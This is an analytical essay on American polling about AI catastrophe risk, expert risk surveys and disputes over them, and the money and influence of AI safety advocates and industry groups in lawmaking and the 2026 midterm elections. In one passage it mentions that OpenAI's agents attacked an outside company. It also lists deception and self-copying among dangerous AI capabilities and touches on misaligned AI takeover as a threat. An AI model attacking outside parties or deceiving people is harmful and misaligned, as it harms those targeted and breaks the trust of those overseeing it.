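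Public support for AI safety rules remains high when pollsters mention a trade-off. In a national poll released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% put innovation first (Civita, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

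Such answers are much weaker evidence of support for any particular law. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security, but did not ask which rules. "Regulation" can mean a limit on deepfakes, a tax on data centers or a licence for frontier models. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was a stream of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. In the poll it covers, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Theusch and a researcher who fears superintelligence would both count towards the majority for regulation, though they might not agree on any part of a bill.

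### Public fear of catastrophe

In the same poll, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% reported in headlines combines the first two groups.

Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still answer that question by saying they are somewhat concerned, as most people are about a fire at home. The London firm Public First instead asked about the size of the risk, in an online poll of 2,064 US adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The top two answers total 37%, almost the same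 as the share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned. Somewhat more than a third of American adults therefore seem to have a strong fear of AI catastrophe, and about as many again have a milder worry.

Public First began its interviews five days after Coxon resigned and one day after Amodei called for a slowdown, so some of this alarm may fade. But in February 2026, well before either event, 63% of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said the same (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the Pew survey, 19% called the pace about right, 2% called it too slow, and 16% chose "not sure",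 an option Pew offered. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow in the AP-NORC poll. These differences may be due as much to the answers each poll offered as to any change in opinion.

The longer trend differs by political camp. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Even so, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 told Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which puts them closer to Harris's voters (70%) than to the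 president.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Critics could fairly cite this against anyone who claims that the public shares Yudkowsky's picture of the future. It is weaker evidence that the public doesn't fear AI catastrophe in general, because a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help would also cause a catastrophe, and SB 53 covers that case. Respondents also had to choose between worries that many people hold together. In experiments with about 10,800 American and British participants, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

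The pollster Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns from a list. The most popular, at 44%, was a single item that combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the figure doesn't show how many people were worried about extinction and how many about scams.

Some critics reply that wealthy donors paid to spread this fear among the public. If true, that would explain why so many people are afraid, but it wouldn't show that the fear is confined to a small group.

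### What the polls cannot show

People may say yes when a pollster asks about extinction from AI but rarely think about it otherwise. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and for AI it has been low. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about, although half thought AI was moving too fast. A group that Alex Bores had just launched commissioned the poll and had no reason to want AI to rank last.

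More people now see AI as a political priority, though. When Navigator Research asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living at 61%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But voters can prefer such candidates, all else being equal, and still base their vote on another issue, such as grocery prices.

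Polls also reveal little about what people know. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in April 2025 only 12% of adults said they knew a great deal about AI and 35% a good amount, and these are their own estimates. When someone who has never heard of alignment says they worry about human survival, the worry is real and counts in a democracy, but it is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

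The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" is a weak test of what people would give up for safety, because a slower AI industry would cost most respondents no money and many would welcome it. Gallup found that 79% of Americans think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 81% of respondents told Quinnipiac that safety matters more than staying at the forefront. Together, these results suggest that most people want both but would choose safety if they could have only one. No one asked them how long a delay to a cancer drug, or how large a Chinese lead, they would accept.

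In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the group's index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

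Extinction may come last because people see nothing they could usefully do about it, or because it seems remote. People can hold either view without thinking extinction impossible, so the trial is compatible with the Quinnipiac result. But it does undermine some campaigners' hope that widespread fear of extinction will turn into a mass movement. Many people report the belief to pollsters, but few act on it. PauseAI, which campaigns on that fear, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

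### What experts estimate

Pirate Wires's claim was about specialists, and four surveys are relevant to it. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group that polled researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The figures still quoted come from 2023, before most of the progress that now worries the industry. Grace, who leads the survey, defends how the group obtained them in *FAQ*. In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed an international panel of experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of the field, surveyed its attendees.

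| Survey | Who answered | Outcome in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at six AI venues | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median probability of 5%, or 10% in one version |
| UCL, 2025 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Any risk, in the researcher's own words | About 3% of respondents named existential risk |
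| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI and its risks | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, within five years | Mean probability of 21.5% for the worst of 24 risks |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field of existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median probability of 25% |

The 5% and the 3% don't conflict, because they measure different things. The 5% is a probability, and half of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of such an outcome at least that high. The 3% is the share of UCL respondents who brought up existential risk without prompting. A researcher who worries mainly about disinformation might name that when asked an open question, and still answer "5%" when asked directly about extinction. The UCL result shows that existential risk is not what most researchers think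 of first, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is zero.

The Delphi panel's figures look the most alarming, partly because its bar for catastrophe is the lowest. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. The panel judged that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new precautions. Losses of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The worst-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, includes deception, weapons design and systems that copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. Other risks on the list, such as inequality and environmental harm, do not involve a machine takeover. Even with practical precautions, the panel gave all 24 risks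 more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which may mean that experts who spread their probabilities over a five-level scale are reluctant to give the top level zero. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

The summit's question asked about a much more severe outcome over a far longer period, but it did not mention AI as the cause. One respondent said most of their probability came from knock-on effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The Delphi study reports means, so its figures are better compared with the summit's mean of 34% than with its median of 25%. The summit's mean was higher than its median because nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more.

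However, most of the gap between 5% and 25% comes from differences in who took part. People accept an invitation to a summit on existential risk because they already think the risk is worth devoting their careers to. Some members of the field objected that the organisers had invited a like-minded group and left others out. The Delphi panel probably leans the same way, though less strongly, since an expert who finds talk of AI risk silly is unlikely to sit through three rounds of it. The AI Impacts survey drew from a broader pool, so it is the fairest test of Pirate Wires's claim, though it is also the one critics have attacked hardest.

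### The quarrel over the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not every researcher accepts this, and thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

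Grace replies that the result holds when the questions are worded differently. Every respondent answered two kinds of question about outcomes like extinction. There were four versions of these questions in total, and the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

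This reply partly answers the objection, because it makes it unlikely that one badly phrased question produced the 5%. But all four versions present extinction as a possibility worth estimating, and someone who has never thought about it may give a small round figure such as 5% when a considered answer would be one in ten thousand. Comparing the four versions can't show how much this matters, since they all do it. The UCL survey avoided suggesting the answer, but it didn't measure probabilities.

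A second dispute is about whether the respondents were representative. AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers and about 15% took part, so those worried about AI might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying participants. Of those who answered one question, 95% finished the survey. Nearly all safety specialists would say they had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, but only about 10% of respondents did.

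Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who did not reply. A rough calculation shows that this would change little. About 17,200 researchers did not reply, so about 1,700 would be refusers. If all of them would have said zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the median for all 20,000 falls at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5% on the figures Grace gives. For the median to be lower, the other non-respondents would also have to differ from the people who answered.

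The survey might have attracted people who wanted to promote a cause, but the evidence is against this. Grace looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have filled in a long survey to promote a cause.

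The same finding helps the critics in another way, because if researchers who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, the number does not reflect much study. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace agrees that the results are rough estimates that call for closer work. The survey is good evidence of widespread unease about extinction among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the chance is 5%. Saeri and colleagues cite a separate tournament in which specialist forecasters estimated the chance at roughly 3% for this century. How well anyone can forecast such a risk is a question about the evidence, not about how many people share the belief.

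Two complaints remain. The first is that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of it goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Anyone who still suspects the group would need to say which step of the survey the money distorted. The second complaint, from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, is harder to answer. AI Impacts drew its list from general AI conferences and left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at the ethics conferences tend to worry more about discrimination and surveillance than extinction, so including them might well have lowered the figure, though they are a small part of the field.

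The UCL survey, which some critics prefer, has weaknesses too. According to Grace, whose own survey competes with it, only 4% of the people invited took part, the researchers chose whom to invite by a method outsiders can't check, and they apparently discarded a fifth of the completed answers.

### Who wants a ban

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on which other options a pollster offers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) polled 2,000 American adults and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% said AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to go on. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety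 can be evaluated, 47% chose to slow down, and the remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Many people who accept a pause when the alternative is full speed thus prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in mid-September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's higher figure is not false, but the institute is a campaigner, and its poll question left out the most popular answer.

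Even the 30% wanted a halt only until someone can evaluate safety, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Fewer people object to AI on principle than the polls on pace might suggest. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits. More people expected AI's use in science and technology to make the average person's life better (45%) than worse (35%), although 59% thought it would cross boundaries that nobody should cross.

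People can also want a halt without believing that catastrophe is likely. Theusch, for example, might vote for one to save his job. Even the summit's 59 leaders, whom critics picture as a sect with a single creed, disagreed widely about how likely catastrophe is. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Asked where the field should put more effort, 73% of them chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger that a misaligned AI will take over.

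Only the last of the three beliefs is held by a minority, which could be as large as three in ten adults. Majorities in both parties want more regulation, and majorities in both feel at least some worry about human survival. The objection that few people want what the advocates want is fair against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but not against disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require less than the independent safety standards that 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would support.

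## How much influence do the advocates have on AI law?

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but legislative staff, think tanks, lobbyists and donors settle much of what a bill contains. A few organised people can influence those decisions more than millions whose views appear only in polls. So even if critics are wrong about how many people fear a catastrophe, they could still be right that a small group drives the law.

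### How a few people can move a law

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion in total, or $200 million each, and save 250 million adults $1 billion, or $4 each. If $10 million of lobbying cuts a company's risk of facing the rule by ten percentage points, the company saves $20 million on average, twice what it spent. An adult who writes to a senator uses more than $4 worth of time, one letter changes almost nothing, and the adult will get the savings anyway if other people's letters succeed. Because everyone in the large group can reason this way, the group may stay silent even though it has as much at stake as the companies.

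Olson's theory fits the companies better than it fits the advocates. Protection from a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to secure it, so the theory predicts that hardly anyone will work for it. Olson did allow for a group member who values a shared benefit enough to pay for it alone, and a billionaire who cares about humanity's survival is roughly such a member. The theory doesn't show whether the people who organise are right.

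Alarm can also spread through ordinary conversation. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the fact that people judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story sets people talking about the danger. Others who know little about it take their neighbours' worry as information and start to worry too. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous, so agreement seems wider than it is, which draws in more people. Eventually legislators feel pressure to act. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, and the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples.

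Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns can do good as well as harm. They proposed insulating civil servants more from mass demands and giving the public an accessible database of scientific findings about risk. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm led the opposition to SB 1047, writes in *Availability Cascades* that he has not come across a more important idea in the last 20 years. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues criticize Sunstein's faith in experts in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argue that rules about risk also express competing visions of how to live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this part of the dispute.

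Some facts about AI fit the cascade. A hundred million people saw one researcher's resignation posts, and AI specialists who had barely thought about extinction gave the same 5% estimate as their colleagues. But the theory also requires that people risk something by voicing doubt, and in Washington they risk little, as the president and his officials have shown. They may risk more inside an AI safety group. The same process can run in reverse, since an official who doesn't want to be called a "doomer" may keep a worry private and make it look rarer than it is. A cascade can also start from a real event, and OpenAI's agents did attack an outside company.

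The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked in government, described a third route in his 1983 *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He observed that people often want regulation because it protects them, as London's weavers did when they obtained a clause about cloth in Magna Carta. Lee explains the title in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban, but a politician could vote for it and cite only the Baptists' reason.

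Andreessen (2023) applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in an essay. The Baptists are people who sincerely expect disaster. The bootleggers are company heads who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open source rivals. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and saying that the bootleggers win.

The theory also applies to people who oppose rules. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, finds the pattern everywhere in government, including in deregulation, with different moral arguments winning under different administrations. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that light regulation would help, so by his own scheme he is a bootlegger. Plenty of people with no such investments sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases or that America must stay ahead of China, and they supply the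 moral argument for leaving the industry alone. Andreessen's financial interest doesn't refute his case against licensing, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Sunday ban was a bad law.

### Fellows, grants and think tanks

Influence comes in degrees. A group has access if lawmakers hear it out, sets the agenda if they take up the subject it cares about, and succeeds if they adopt a rule they would not have adopted without it. Reporters can document access fairly easily, but to show success they have to judge what would have happened without the group.

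The best-known evidence of access is Bordelon's (2023) Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

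The funded fellows were well placed to influence AI law. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was then running an inquiry into AI regulation. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) notes that each of the three senators who helped him lead it had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing regime and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay such salaries.

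The critics Politico quoted feared that the fellows would push Congress to focus on long-term risks rather than on rules that would bind technology firms sooner. Congress later passed neither a licensing law nor a general law on present-day AI harms, so there is little proof that the fellows succeeded.

Horizon's money came from people worried about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received $2.9 million in starting funds from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders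 had a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen fellows for ideology and that their host offices direct their work. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

The newspaper came closest to linking a fellow with a bill in its reporting on Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. His office drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China while it hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked if the fellow had helped. Even if the fellow had drafted the bill, Banks could want it for trade and defence reasons unrelated to extinction.

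Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a better example of success. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of limits on selling advanced chips to China. Matheny went on to run the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, and told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

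Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, concluded that AI companies were steering Biden's policy from the inside. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also points out that Trump has hired AI experts under the same law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to work in the White House. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

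Without these people, the chip controls might have come later or looked different. The controls would still have had powerful supporters, because many defence specialists want to deny China advanced chips whatever they think of superintelligence. So the case shows that a funded network helped to shape policy, but it is poor evidence that the fear of extinction led to the controls.

One of the funder's staff, lukeprog, goes further in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples are government institutes that test AI, a draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, companies' own safety policies, and the chip controls. He has an interest in believing his field's work mattered, but critics could fairly quote him. None of his examples is an American statute, though,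 and a new president can undo a predecessor's executive actions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration later rescinded a Biden rule restricting chip exports.

### A billion dollars and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX. The figure critics cite most often is her estimate that these philanthropists have put more than $1 billion into the cause, reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

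In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explains that the total grew because two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding that sum brings them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and the institute's money makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher. Most of that money was a gift of cryptocurrency from Buterin, and an organisation can hold such a gift for years before spending it. The estimate also covers research on the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million, and much of that kind of money pays for technical work in laboratories. A billion dollars is a reasonable estimate of what the movement's donors have committed, but not of spending to change the law.

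David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, used the estimate in November 2025 to argue that "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is weak, because China and the United States differ in much besides Open Philanthropy's grants, including press freedom. Matthew Adelstein, a student and blogger, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Much of the public's fear of AI is therefore not about extinction, the risk that donors are accused of paying to publicize.

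Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that much of its work promotes scientific progress, and that it supports nonpartisan efforts to manage AI's risks so that people can enjoy its benefits. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest. Weiss-Blatt says the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

They may both be partly right. The organisations on her map disagree about a lot, since some want a pause in development while others accept grants to make the next model safer. Coefficient Giving names other funds that advise donors independently of it. It also argues that AI safety gets far less than climate philanthropy, which received $9–15 billion in 2023. But it makes that comparison to explain why people should give more, and climate groups are not the advocates' opponents on AI law. Still, hundreds of organisations with different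 aims do not act as a single body. Shared funding matters more when they agree. A senator who hears the same warning from ten think tanks should not count it as ten independent opinions if one foundation supports them all.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, goes much further than Weiss-Blatt. It describes a pipeline of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion still to come, largely from the promises of Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares. About 86% of the total has therefore not been spent. The part already spent includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. The report also records that Trump barred Anthropic from federal agencies and that the secretary of war declared it a risk to the supply chain, which fits badly with the report's picture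 of a dominant network.

Sacks separately charges that Anthropic uses fear to capture its regulators. He first made the charge in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. To support it, Sacks would have to identify a rule that Anthropic supports and that hurts its rivals more than itself. SB 53 is a poor example because it spares small start-ups. The chip controls fit the charge better, since they hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would override some state laws, would also suit the company.

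Some advocates also profit from AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn, the safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally, but his charity still has more money when Anthropic does well. The Next Web finds that the whole field depends in the same way on a handful of AI firms, through money from founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets. Safety groups with such donors may find it hard to call for measures that would ruin those firms.

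### The industry's own small group

Criticisms of the advocates' donors can also be tested on the people who oppose them. Campaign Legal Center does this in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), calling the companies, executives and investors who fund AI politics an "incredibly small group". Before the 2026 elections, they had together given over $180 million to political committees and groups that don't disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among them, alongside OpenAI and Andreessen.

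The largest of these operations is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and one set of federal rules in place of state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, it also aims to punish lawmakers who push state rules.

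Companies also lobby directly. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. That total includes lobbying on taxes, antitrust and other issues, so comparing it with Horizon's budget would overstate what the companies spent on AI. But the money does buy them steady access to lawmakers. When the Senate held AI listening sessions in 2023, critics complained that senators were hearing mostly from executives.

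Lobbying may also have changed some minds. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, with allies including Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, to present AI as a business opportunity that would go to China under strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent, which was a sensible question whoever had prompted it. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte said that his colleagues had become more realistic and that the dangers did not include an army of evil robots. But by September 2026 he was urging quick action, so two years of lobbying had apparently not settled the matter for him.

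Some officials have had money at stake too. Sacks came to the White House from his own venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. *The New York Times* reported in late 2025 that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while helping to set AI policy. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. He has since left office and started an AI super PAC. If Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is a reason to look closely at the think tanks he funds, Sacks's investments are at least as good a reason to look closely at the policies he promoted, because Sacks held office.

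### The 2026 elections

Both sides could spend their money openly in the midterms. Anthropic is the main backer of Public First, a network that rivals Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending this gift on elections, and that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates friendly to the industry.

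By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on congressional candidates by 6 November. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million from another tracker. The industry was outspent in the recorded spending, so complaints about rich donors also apply to the groups that want more regulation.

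These totals are incomplete. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so much of its money seems to have gone to things the trackers don't count as candidate spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

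| Network | Main backers | General-election results reported by Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Four Democrats won and four Republicans lost; one Republican senator won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

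The biggest fight came earlier, in New York's Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another critic of the industry who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

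After that the industry network grew cautious. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It took one large risk, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

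A group can build an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The crypto industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts nine losses for crypto and AI money combined in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million behind losers and $28.3 million behind winners. Most of that money came from crypto.

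Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and predicting a Democratic win in every race would have gotten almost every result in the table right, so these results shouldn't be read as a victory for the safety donors. The exceptions are Senator Pete Ricketts, the Republican whom Public First supported in Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. Even Ricketts owes Public First little, since crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. In Florida's 25th District, the two big networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's choice, the Democrat, won.

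The AI groups' $79 million would also be only about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts in House and Senate primaries and general elections. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 races (69%), but donors like to back likely winners, so the money may not have caused the victories.

Voters had their own objections to the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races, and local voters decided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People can object to a data center's size and electricity use without hearing about superintelligence from Open Philanthropy.

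### What each side has won

The advocates have won less in enacted law than their access would suggest. They have won two state disclosure laws, both weaker than the bills they first backed, and no federal statute. Their concerns shaped SB 53, but it still needed the agreement of a majority of California's legislators and a governor who had already refused the advocates once.

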